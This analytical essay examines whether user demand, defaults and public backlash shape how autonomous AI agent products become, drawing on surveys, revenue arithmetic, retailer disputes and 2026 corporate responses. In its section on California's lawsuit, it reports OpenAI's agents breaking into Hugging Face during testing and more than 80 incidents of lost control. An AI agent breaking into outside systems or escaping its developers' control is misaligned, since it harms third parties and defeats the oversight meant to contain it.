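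Comparing OpenAI with its rivals would help a little. If people had lost confidence in OpenAI in particular, use of its agents should have grown more slowly than use of similar products from Anthropic or Google. But those companies were releasing new models too, which could explain a difference in growth. The comparison would also miss a loss of confidence in every company's agents, which a story about agents escaping control might cause.

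Users might also have reacted without leaving. Someone who reads about the break-in may keep using Codex every week but make it ask before running commands, or stop giving it access to their email. The number of weekly users would then stay the same while the autonomy they allow falls. OpenAI could check for this by comparing users' permission settings in the days just before and after the news became public, a period short enough that few other things would have changed. It could then ask a random sample of those users whether they had heard about the break-in. If those who had heard tightened their settings and the others didn't, the news would be a likely cause, though people who follow AI news closely may also adjust their settings more often.

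## Whether demand decides how autonomous products become

Use of AI kept growing in 2026 even as opinion of it worsened, so customers probably influence AI products more through what they buy and use than through what they tell pollsters. Some people consider this influence a main reason agents are spreading. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of advanced AI, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems act as agents because it makes business sense and users want it.

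The argument that demand decides how autonomous products become needs four premises:

1. Buyers have settled preferences about how much autonomy a product should have.
2. Developers can observe those preferences.
3. Developers' revenue depends on meeting them.
4. Changing a product's autonomy is the best way to meet them.

Even if all four are true, developers may have other reasons to build agents, and might still build them if demand were much lower.

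### Choices that depend on the default

Research on defaults in areas other than AI autonomy shows that many people's final choice depends on the option they start with. Someone with a settled preference about autonomy should end up with the same setting whatever the product's default.

In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that changed how employees joined its retirement savings plan. New employees had to sign up until April 1998, when the company began enrolling them automatically unless they opted out. By the middle of 1999, 86 per cent of employees hired under the new rule belonged to the plan, compared with 49 per cent of those hired in the year before it. The earlier group had had longer to join, so different wishes about saving are unlikely to explain the gap. Most automatically enrolled employees also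 kept the default saving rate of 3 per cent of pay and the default fund, a combination that hardly anyone had chosen before.

Permission settings in an AI product could work the same way. Suppose that of 100 users, 20 insist on approving each purchase, 20 insist on not having to, and 60 keep the default. Then 80 will approve their purchases if the default requires it, and 80 will let the product buy on its own if it doesn't. Either way, the developer will see 80% of its customers using the default and may conclude that it judged demand correctly.

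A later meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. According to Columbia Business School, defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. At that effect size, if people would otherwise split evenly between two options, about 63 per cent choose an option when it is the default and 37 per cent when the other one is. The effect was larger for consumer decisions, and when people took the default as a recommendation or as the normal state. Both could apply to Claude Code's auto mode, since users may reasonably assume that Anthropic would not have made it the default unless it was safe.

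These averages are probably too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, re-examined a large collection of studies on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. Once they corrected for researchers' tendency to publish positive results, no evidence remained that nudges as a whole work. Defaults are among the stronger nudges, so they may still have an effect. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) gives an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations for defaults, but this is based on only 14 results, and the true value could plausibly be from 0.17 to 1.00.

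Default effects can also fade. Choi, Laibson and colleagues, in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed nine company savings plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6 per cent of income in the long run, partly because people change jobs and withdraw the money. Some plans also raise contributions automatically over time, but only 40 per cent of employees with that default accepted the first increase. People easily notice a smaller pay packet or an unwanted $300 ticket bought by an agent. Defaults probably have more influence over permissions whose effects users rarely see, such as which files an agent may read.

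Some people have firm preferences about autonomy. In a survey of programmers by Wu and colleagues, stable differences between individuals explained far more of the variation in autonomy than the kind of work did. But developers can't just find out how much autonomy their other customers want, because that depends partly on what the developers offer first.

### What developers can observe

Developers know which settings people use, but it is harder to find out why. People who accept nearly every request from an agent may trust it or may have stopped reading the requests, and the records look the same in both cases.

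Developers often don't know whose wishes they are observing. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a poll of Americans in which 36 per cent of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work. Only about 18 per cent said their job gave them access to a chatbot, and another 18 per cent weren't sure. At least half of those using AI for work therefore knew of no access through their employer, and many were presumably using free or personal accounts. When someone with a personal account hands over a whole spreadsheet, the developer may be seeing the effect of a manager's deadline rather than the user's own preference.

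Shops' restrictions also hide some demand. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), 59.7 per cent of Americans' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website. Some of those shoppers probably preferred to complete the purchase themselves, while others may have been happy to let an agent do it, but Amazon blocks outside agents. Either way, the developer's records show a shopper who took the assistant's advice and then left.

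Developers could learn much more by randomly giving people different versions of a product and then letting them switch. With some effort, a developer could therefore make the premise true, at least for its existing customers, but it would still learn little about people who never try the product.

### When the buyer is an employer

Often one person pays for an agent that does another person's work. This changes the delegation rule from the flight example, because an employer can ignore the value an employee places on choosing.

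Suppose a designer enjoys choosing the pictures for a brochure. An agent could save $20 worth of the designer's time, but its errors would cost an expected $9 and supervising it would cost $4. If the designer would pay $10 to keep choosing the pictures, the total cost of delegating is $23, which is more than the $20 saved, so the designer would rather do the job. An employer who counts only errors and supervision sees a cost of $13 and buys the agent. The designer's preference affects the employer's decision only if ignoring it would lead to worse brochures or make the designer leave.

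Visa's survey with Morning Consult also covered 512 business decision-makers. Chain Store Age reports that 53 per cent of the businesses would let AI agents negotiate prices or terms with other agents. Among consumers, 38 per cent were comfortable with AI completing a purchase. Firms may well be more willing than consumers to let agents act, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because an agent can negotiate a price without having authority to accept it.

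The article also gives a figure of 88 per cent for almost the same question put to businesses, but that may cover only a subgroup, so the lower figure is safer to use. The article also reports that 77 per cent of the businesses were using or piloting AI. This shows little about autonomy, because a firm would count even if only one team were trying out a chatbot.

### Nine customers who bring in most of the money

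Even among individuals, a small group can matter more to a developer than everyone else combined. A hypothetical assistant has 100 users, nine of whom delegate whole tasks and pay $200 a month for a plan that allows it. Five others pay $20 a month, mostly to ask more questions, and the rest use the free version.

| Group (hypothetical) | Users | Monthly price | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
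| Delegate whole tasks | 9 | $200 | $1,800 |
| Other subscribers | 5 | $20 | $100 |
| Free users | 86 | $0 | $0 |

The nine heavy delegators pay $1,800 of the $1,900, about 95 per cent. A poll of all 100 users might find that 91 don't want an agent to do whole tasks, but the developer could lose most of its revenue by following that majority. It would need ten new $20 subscribers to replace the revenue from one $200 customer.

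The example assumes that heavy delegators are profitable, but they may not be. An agent that works for hours uses far more computing than a chatbot that answers a question. If each of the nine customers used $190 worth of computing a month and each of the five used $1 worth, the nine would bring in a total of $90 after those costs and the five would bring in $95.

OpenAI's finances in mid-2025 looked very different from this example. ChatGPT had 35 million consumer subscribers in July and nearly 800 million weekly users in August, according to Epoch AI, so only 4 to 5 per cent of users were paying as individuals. At $20 a month each, those subscribers would have brought in $8.4 billion a year, or 70 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue of $12 billion. Epoch AI treats this estimate as a minimum because some subscribers were on the $200 plan.

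The same figures limit how much the $200 customers could have contributed. Each one adds $2,160 a year to the $8.4 billion, and only $3.6 billion of revenue remained, so there could have been at most about 1.7 million of them, even if businesses and software developers had paid OpenAI nothing. In that impossible case, the $200 customers would have supplied a third of the revenue and the $20 customers two-thirds. So unless many subscribers had large discounts, people paying $20 a month were OpenAI's main source of revenue.

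Most AI users were probably not looking for an agent when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. In an Epoch AI poll later that year, 58 per cent of AI users had looked up information with AI in the past week, 32 per cent had used it for help with writing and 30 per cent for advice. OpenAI was acting on the demand it expected. Following its current revenue would have meant concentrating on better answers.

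The balance has probably moved towards heavy delegators since then. Epoch AI judged in December 2025 that consumers' share of OpenAI's revenue was falling as its business products grew. By June 2026, Codex was producing most of the text that OpenAI's models generated for business accounts. The volume of text doesn't measure revenue, but firms that use that much of it are valuable customers. Revenue therefore gives developers a reason to meet demand for autonomy, though the demand that matters for revenue increasingly comes from businesses and a minority of individuals.

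### Other ways to satisfy a customer

A customer may turn down an agent because they want less autonomy or for some other reason. In the flight example, the traveller with a non-refundable ticket refuses to delegate at a 5 per cent error rate because the total cost of $24 is more than the $20 saved. A developer could win this customer in three ways.

| Change to the product | Total cost to the traveller | Gain from delegating |
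|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval before paying | $19.50 | $0.50 |
| Cut the error rate to 3 per cent | $18.00 | $2.00 |
| Book refundable tickets at the same price | $11.50 | $8.50 |

A refundable ticket helps most, and reducing the agent's autonomy least. The refundable ticket leaves the agent's authority unchanged, though in practice it usually costs more. Instant Checkout's problems also had little to do with autonomy, since its shoppers needed a shared basket and their loyalty points.

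If a programmer has to answer 100 of an agent's requests in an afternoon, making the agent more accurate doesn't make answering them less tedious. Having it ask less often may be the only change that helps. The case for developers changing autonomy in response to demand is therefore much stronger for programming agents than for shopping agents.

Developers can also offer several levels of autonomy and let each customer choose one, so demand has a direct effect. But developers still decide which levels exist, which one is the default and what each costs.

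### Advice or action: an argument from before chatbots

Some writers expected AI to become more autonomous regardless of what consumers asked for. The debate over this began years before ChatGPT and was about AI far more capable than any shopping assistant, but parts of it apply to current products.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could remain a tool. Karnofsky, then a director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing the institute, a charity concerned with the risks of very intelligent machines. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares routes, scores them and shows the driver the best one. He described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first work out which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out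 the action.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can always leave out the execution. Karnofsky thought that a highly capable AI without the execution step would be extremely useful and much safer, and that people should picture advanced AI this way by default. He also answered the objection that developers would choose agents to gain power ahead of their rivals. He wrote that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution about letting computers act, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

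Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), replied that systems limited to advice would lose out. One of this independent writer's arguments is about speed. If a person has to approve every action, the person eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much this matters:

**Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *k*)**

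Here *h* is the share of the original time that the person takes, and *k* is how many times faster the machine becomes. Suppose a job takes an hour, with 50 minutes of machine work and ten minutes of human review, so *h* is one-sixth. If the machine becomes ten times faster, its part takes five minutes and the whole job takes 15, so the job is four times faster. It can never be more than six times faster, because the review still takes ten minutes. Dropping the review would have saved a sixth of the time originally, but after the tenfold speedup it would save two-thirds. As the agent gets faster, approval therefore takes a larger share of the total time, even if the reviewer works as before.

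Branwen's other main argument is that acting makes an AI more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to work on a problem and which outside programs to use should find better answers than one that can't. An agent can also decline to act and just give advice, so in principle it can do anything a tool can. Branwen acknowledges that this assumes the agent can learn when acting doesn't help.

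### Where the case for agents is strong

Branwen's argument from speed is strongest when a rival gains by being faster. In high-speed share trading, one of the essay's examples, a firm that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose money to one that doesn't. A software company may lose customers to a competitor whose agents finish products sooner. But a traveller who takes a minute to check a flight to Denver isn't competing with anyone, except perhaps other travellers who want the same fare.

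The argument also assumes that the person adds little. Branwen gives the example of chess played with the help of computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Chess has a fixed aim, however, so a program can become better at it than any person. The right gift or holiday depends partly on the taste of the person choosing it, so an agent may still need to ask about that taste however intelligent it becomes.

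The argument from intelligence mostly supports autonomy in how an assistant works. An assistant that can search widely, run calculations and check its own results will probably recommend better flights, but it can do all of that without being allowed to pay for them. A developer could accept everything Branwen says about the value of acting and still sell a product that leaves payment to the user.

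Branwen also argues from demand, claiming that users want agents. In the essay's example, drivers want to arrive without driving rather than get good directions. This argument is persuasive for work that people would like to avoid, and the growth of Codex and ChatGPT Work supports it. It is less persuasive for decisions, since the surveys found that many people wanted the work done but wanted to approve the result.

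Branwen expects people to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse, and accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow their adoption. Shopping agents in 2026 were considerably worse than a careful shopper at difficult purchases, so their slow start doesn't refute the prediction. A better test will be whether most shoppers let agents make purchases without approving each one, once agents seldom make mistakes.

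Developers' own use of agents is a more immediate reason to build them. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already rely heavily on them, and a company that expects agents to speed up its research has reason to improve them even if it never sells one. This internal demand helps explain why agents become able to do longer jobs. It is a weaker explanation for why a consumer product should make purchases without asking the user, because a company can give its engineers and its customers different permissions.

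Competition can increase or reduce customers' influence. In the hypothetical example, if five of the nine heavy delegators left for a rival whose agent asked fewer questions, the developer would lose $1,000 of its $1,900, so customers who can switch easily have real power over it. But a developer may also release an agent before many people want it, because it expects rivals to do the same and doesn't want to start late. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer is responding to customers or to rivals. One sign that it is responding to rivals would be that it keeps investing in an agent that attracts few users while they do the same.

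### Products that nobody uses

Developers don't seem to decide alone how autonomous products become, since companies drop or redesign agents that fail to attract users, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent and Instant Checkout. Developers can offer an agent for their own reasons, but they can't make people use it, and running an unpopular one takes money and staff time.

OpenAI continued to pursue autonomy after these failures. ChatGPT Work and dots do longer jobs with less supervision than ChatGPT agent did, while ChatGPT Wallet asks the user to approve every payment. This combination is close to what people asked for in the surveys, which suggests that demand had some influence.

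But worries about fraud, mistakes, lawsuits or reputation could have led OpenAI to the same design, and the products alone don't show how much each reason contributed.

The evidence is consistent with demand having a limited influence on how autonomous products become. Developers had reasons to build agents before many consumers wanted them, and low use has forced developers to redesign some of those agents. But while low use shows that something is wrong, developers can't tell from it whether to make the next version more autonomous, less autonomous, or just cheaper and faster.

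### Shops that won't let agents in

A shop might refuse to deal with an agent even if its developer and the customer agree that it should buy within a price limit. The longest dispute over this is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for a user.

In March 2026 Amazon won a court order that kept Perplexity's Comet agent out of Amazon accounts. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled the order on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under laws against hacking. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and its agent sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the agent as a tool, and that Perplexity's servers don't access it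 just by receiving pictures and sending instructions. An agent that fills a basket would not count as a tool under Karnofsky's definition, but the court was deciding whom the law can hold responsible.

The judges also considered shoppers' interests, writing that the ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, had joined two civil liberties groups in urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the laws. In September the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

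The ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents. Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service, and the case has gone back to a lower court. The ruling's reasoning may not apply to agents such as OpenAI's dots, because they work from a cloud computer rather than the shopper's own.

Later that month, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant, and that it gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

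Amazon also has a commercial motive. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) argues that retailers like Amazon want to keep human visitors' attention so they can sell it to advertisers and suggest extra purchases. An agent that goes straight to the right batteries doesn't look at the advertisements. In Visa's survey with Morning Consult, nearly half of the younger adults who used AI shopping assistants said the recommendations had led them to buy things they wouldn't otherwise have considered. The company that runs the assistant can therefore gain sales that a shop would like to influence itself.

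Amazon is building its own agent, so it evidently doesn't object to agents in general. That fits the commercial explanation, but it doesn't rule out the security one, since Amazon can inspect and control its own software much more easily than Meta's.

Other retailers have made different choices. Shopify welcomed Muse, and PYMNTS reports that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, a fashion company, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. When someone picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own assistant takes over the basket. A shopper who wants the same help from the same agent can therefore delegate a whole purchase at QVC but only the product search at Amazon.

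Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) found retailers still divided in November, as the holiday season began, over whether to accept AI agents. Shoppers could give Amazon a reason to reconsider its position by taking their orders to shops that accept agents. But about three in five AI-assisted purchases still end on Amazon's website, so it has little reason to change yet.

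## How public mood reaches product decisions

Public mood can affect an AI product only by changing decisions at the company. Customers may leave, which reduces revenue. Criticism may damage the company's reputation even while people keep using the product. Legislators, regulators or courts may force a change. These pressures can occur together, since a wave of cancellations is also bad publicity.

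Companies made changes after public criticism in 2025 and 2026, but few of those changes reduced what an AI product could do without a person's approval.

### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, hours after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's. Anthropic had rejected terms that might have allowed surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that angry users posted guides to deleting ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude, and that Claude took first place in Apple's store that weekend.

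Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. On 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's app almost four times as often as the day before, a rise of 295 per cent. Downloads fell by 13 per cent that day and another 5 per cent the next. Claude's downloads roughly doubled in two days. These figures show that people reacted quickly, but not how many customers OpenAI lost, because the previous day's number of uninstalls may have been small and deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription.

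OpenAI amended the contract on 2 March. According to the update to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles "as clear as possible". Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates ‘opportunistic and sloppy’ Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

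The protest therefore changed the terms for one very large customer within three days. But risk analysts at RANE (2026) pointed out that Altman mentioned no change on autonomous weapons. The contract bars OpenAI's system from directing such weapons independently, but only where law or policy requires human control, and the amendment didn't change that wording. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled explanations only raised more doubts about what it would do for the government. The amendment didn't affect what ChatGPT could do for ordinary users, and the protest hadn't been about that.

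The campaign, QuitGPT, continued into the summer. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes it as a youth-led movement worried about OpenAI's power and influence. By mid-June, QuitGPT had counted 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (Everything-PR, 2026), an article about the political donations of OpenAI's president.

Even 700,000 real cancellations would be hard to see in OpenAI's totals, because people often drop AI subscriptions. The biggest providers keep fewer than half their subscribers for a year (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). Mark Egan and three other researchers studied American card payments and found that 2.9 per cent of consumers were paying at least one of four major AI providers in April 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*).

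If OpenAI still had the 35 million subscribers it had in mid-2025 and was losing half of them a year, about five million would have left for various reasons between the Pentagon deal and mid-June. If all 700,000 people who signed the boycott pledge had been paying and then cancelled, they would have added about 13 per cent to those losses. AdNews' *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* (2026), an opinion article, mentions a drop in paid subscriptions, but cheaper rivals or a better free version could also explain such a drop. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in the same month that the boycott had 700,000 pledges.

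AI products also don't necessarily become less autonomous when customers leave a company. Many of the people who left ChatGPT went to Claude, and in March Anthropic introduced auto mode, which lets its programming agent take most actions without asking. A programmer who switched in protest at a military contract could have ended up with a more autonomous assistant than before.

### Complaints about Windows

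Many Windows users who dislike a change can't easily switch to another system, because their employer chose Windows or their programs need it, but they can complain. In November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows at Microsoft, posted that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS", meaning an operating system in which AI agents carry out tasks. The post had over 700,000 views and so many hostile replies that Davuluri closed them, according to Windows Latest's *Windows is turning into an Agentic OS* (2025).

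Microsoft first responded by changing its tone. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI* (2025) reports that Davuluri assured developers the company cared about them, but that Microsoft said it would keep adding AI. TechRepublic's *Windows President Reacts to AI Critics* notes that he gave no specific changes or dates.

On 20 March 2026, Microsoft promised in *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026) to cut "unnecessary Copilot entry points", the buttons and menu items that open its AI assistant, starting with four built-in apps, including Photos and Notepad. Davuluri said the changes responded to several months of user feedback. The Copilot cut was only one of seven immediate changes, which also included a movable taskbar and less disruptive updates. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Dials Back Copilot, Pledges Windows 11 Quality Overhaul* (2026) also traces the letter to complaints about both buggy updates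 and unwanted AI. Public mood about AI was probably part of the reason for the changes, but Microsoft also had many other problems to fix.

The changes took a long time to reach most people. Microsoft's July progress report, *Windows quality* (2026), said many of the improvements would start reaching more Windows 11 computers in the autumn, almost a year after the original post.

By then Microsoft clearly wasn't retreating from AI. In September it was removing or renaming some Copilot features while planning to build AI more deeply into Windows, according to *Microsoft veut moins de boutons Copilot dans Windows 11* (Claessens, 2026), an article on the French site Clubic. Later that month, *The AI built for work* (Rubino, 2026) described a new Copilot that was simpler and more capable. In October Microsoft announced that eight AI commands would disappear from File Explorer, but people could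 still find the functions elsewhere, according to *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11* (Claessens, 2026).

Users who were tired of Copilot buttons therefore got much of what they wanted, but those who objected to agents in their operating system got very little, because an agent can have the same permissions no matter how many buttons open it.

### An off switch that few people use

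Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, responded faster. On 16 December 2025 its new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, set out a plan to add more AI to Firefox. By 19 December, after fierce criticism, Mozilla had promised a single button to turn off all the new features, according to Techzine's *Mozilla tries to quell turmoil, promises AI ‘kill switch’*.

Mozilla released the switch on 24 February 2026, ten weeks after announcing the plan. In *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, the company said it was listening to its community and acting on its existing commitment to choice. Enzor-DeMeo later said the switch had already been "on the roadmap" but he "expedited it" because of the feedback. If so, the criticism affected when Mozilla released the switch more than whether it did.

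Only 1 per cent of Firefox users have turned off all the AI features, and another 3 per cent have turned off some, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. The article concludes that people wanted the option but didn't want to use it. That may be true of some, but the percentages don't show whether the people who complained turned the features off. If the percentages cover all of Firefox's 200 million or so monthly users, two million people turned off all the AI features, more than enough to account for the angry comments. Many other users may never have opened the settings, since most people tend to keep defaults.

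Because the figure is low, an off switch is an attractive response for a company. Suppose a browser has 100 users and four of them would leave if they couldn't turn its AI off. Removing the AI would keep those four, but a switch would also keep them while leaving the AI on for the other 96.

Mozilla went on to add more AI to Firefox. In August it launched Smart Window, an optional AI mode with a heavy emphasis on user control (Lausson, 2026, *Mozilla intègre l'IA Smart Window à Firefox, en espérant ne braquer personne*). Smart Window summarises pages, helps with research and groups tabs (Linuxiac, 2026, *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant*), so it mostly advises and organises. By September Mozilla was promoting its AI controls, originally a concession to critics, in *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*.

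Some Windows users doubt that optional features stay optional. When Microsoft planned to offer Copilot as an optional addition to the Windows search box, TechRadar's *Microsoft plans two big interface changes for Windows 11* quoted one reaction as "Opt-in always becomes opt-out later". This isn't always true, but Claude Code's auto mode went from an option in March to the default for new sessions on many plans in August.

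### California's lawsuit

Legal action is slower, but a company can't ignore a court the way it can ignore online comments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

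*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Before the suit, OpenAI had announced better-isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The lawsuit can't have caused these changes, though fear of one might have. The measures restrict agents only while OpenAI is testing them, so they don't reduce what customers' agents can do.

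Public mood may not have caused the lawsuit, either. Agents breaking into another company's systems would be a good reason to investigate even if most people loved AI, though an elected attorney general may also pay attention to what voters are angry about.

The suit could still affect products. California wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled customers, they would total $5 billion. If the count is low, the orders and the surrender of profits may matter much more than the penalties.

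Part of the case is about OpenAI's promises, which Bonta calls deceptive. A company can correct a misleading safety promise by making its agents safer or by promising less, which would leave the product unchanged. The case was less than three weeks old in early December, so there is no ruling yet to show which of these OpenAI would have to do.

Legal action can also leave agents freer, as when the appeals court lifted the ban on Perplexity's shopping agent in August.

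### Which responses reduce autonomy

The companies' responses differ in how much they change what an AI system may do.

| Type of response | Example | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a feature | Microsoft disables "Ask Copilot" in the taskbar | Unclear, because a unified Copilot app was replacing it |
| Making features optional | Mozilla lets people turn off Firefox's AI | None for the 96% who leave everything on |
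| Adding limits | OpenAI rules out domestic surveillance in its Pentagon contract | Restricts one use, not how independently the AI works |
| Adding limits | OpenAI isolates its tests | Restricts agents during testing |
| Changing the presentation | Microsoft removes or renames Copilot buttons | None |

None of these companies clearly gave up an agent's ability to act because the public objected. The taskbar feature comes closest. Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* says Microsoft wanted to "incorporate feedback", but the company was reorganising Copilot at the same time and might have dropped the feature anyway.

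Limits and approvals are harder to classify, because they can make a company willing to release a product it would otherwise hold back. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 million from an agent that can pay for things, and a public backlash would cost it $50 million. If it puts the chance of a backlash at 10 per cent, the expected cost is $5 million, so it releases the agent. If public mood worsens and its estimate rises to 25 per cent, the expected cost is $12.5 million, so it waits.

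Now suppose that requiring approval for each payment cuts the cost of a backlash to $20 million, but also cuts earnings to $8 million because the agent is less convenient. If the chance of a backlash is still 25 per cent, its expected cost is $5 million, which leaves an expected gain of $3 million, so the company releases the agent with approvals. The result is less autonomy than the company first planned, but more than if it had released nothing.

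Public scepticism may be why ChatGPT Wallet requires approval for every purchase, though concern about fraud could also explain it. OpenAI expects to drop this step later for some purchases. If it does, scepticism may have made the company start more cautiously without affecting how much autonomy its agents eventually have.

### New agents in a sceptical year

Comparing some of 2026's poll results with the year's major releases gives little support to the idea that low public trust made companies reduce autonomy. If it had, they should have released fewer agents, or more restricted ones, as the polls worsened.

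| 2026 | Public mood in the US | Release |
|---|---|---|
| March | 55% expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life, up from 44% in April 2025 | Anthropic introduces auto mode |
| May to July | 36% do not trust AI at all, up from 27% in August 2025 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work |
| September | 64% think AI is developing too quickly | OpenAI launches dots, agents that keep working after the user leaves |
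| November | 72% do not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, up from 49% the year before | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet |

Every product in the table lets AI do more on its own, or do something new with the user's approval. Wallet is especially hard to reconcile with the theory, because OpenAI launched a way for agents to pay just as Americans were losing interest in shopping with AI.

The comparison doesn't account for the time it takes to build products. An agent released in September may reflect decisions made the previous winter. But public mood was already worsening then on several measures, so allowing for a delay of six to nine months doesn't make the theory fit much better. A longer delay might, since Gallup's results had been improving until 2025. If the delay can be any length, almost any release can be matched to some earlier poll, so the theory needs to specify the delay before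 anyone can test it properly.

The releases also can't show what companies would have done if the public mood had been better. OpenAI might have let Wallet pay without approval, or launched dots in the spring.

A better comparison comes from March, when Microsoft and Anthropic faced the same American public but moved in different directions. Microsoft promised fewer Copilot buttons in Windows, while Anthropic let Claude Code act with fewer interruptions. Complaints from each company's own users can explain this difference, which national mood can't. Many Windows users hadn't asked for Copilot, while programmers had chosen Claude Code and were approving nearly everything it proposed. Complaints about a product are therefore a better way to predict changes to it than polls about AI.

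### Whether bad moods matter more than good ones

A bad public mood could slow autonomous products more than a good one speeds them up. In the payment agent example, the company releases the agent when the chance of a backlash is 10 per cent. If a worse mood raises that chance to 25 per cent, the company doesn't release it. If a better mood lowers the chance to 2 per cent, the expected profit rises from $5 million to $9 million, but the company would have released the agent anyway.

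The effect of public mood on a product decision depends on what the company already plans to do. A cautious bank that sees a 25 per cent chance of a backlash would already be holding its agent back, so only a better mood could change its decision. The developers of the leading AI models had strong reasons to build agents and were already releasing them quickly in 2026, so a bad mood probably had more scope to change their decisions than a good one.

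The known cases fit this, but they are a biased sample. Journalists write about companies that back down after an outcry, but usually not about those that release an agent a month early because nobody seems to mind. Companies may also cancel plans privately because they fear a backlash, so the public record could understate the effect of negative public mood too.

There have also been too few swings in public mood to compare. Gallup's polls show only one improvement and one decline since 2023, and Pew's show hardly any change. Companies released products with more autonomy during both swings, but AI models were improving throughout, which alone could explain the releases. Separating the effect of mood from that of technical progress would require several more swings and a consistent way to score each product's autonomy.

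The Microsoft and Mozilla cases give a rough idea of how long a backlash lasts. Mozilla launched its optional AI mode eight months after the December outcry. Microsoft presented a more capable Copilot ten months after Davuluri's post. Both companies changed how they offered AI and then kept adding it, so the backlash may have delayed some features but doesn't seem to have stopped the overall plan. Two companies over one year can't show whether a larger or longer backlash would do more.

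Internal documents would be better evidence than release dates, because they could show whether managers discussed public opinion when they set an agent's permissions. Lawsuits sometimes make such documents public, but California has had little success so far in getting them from OpenAI. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).
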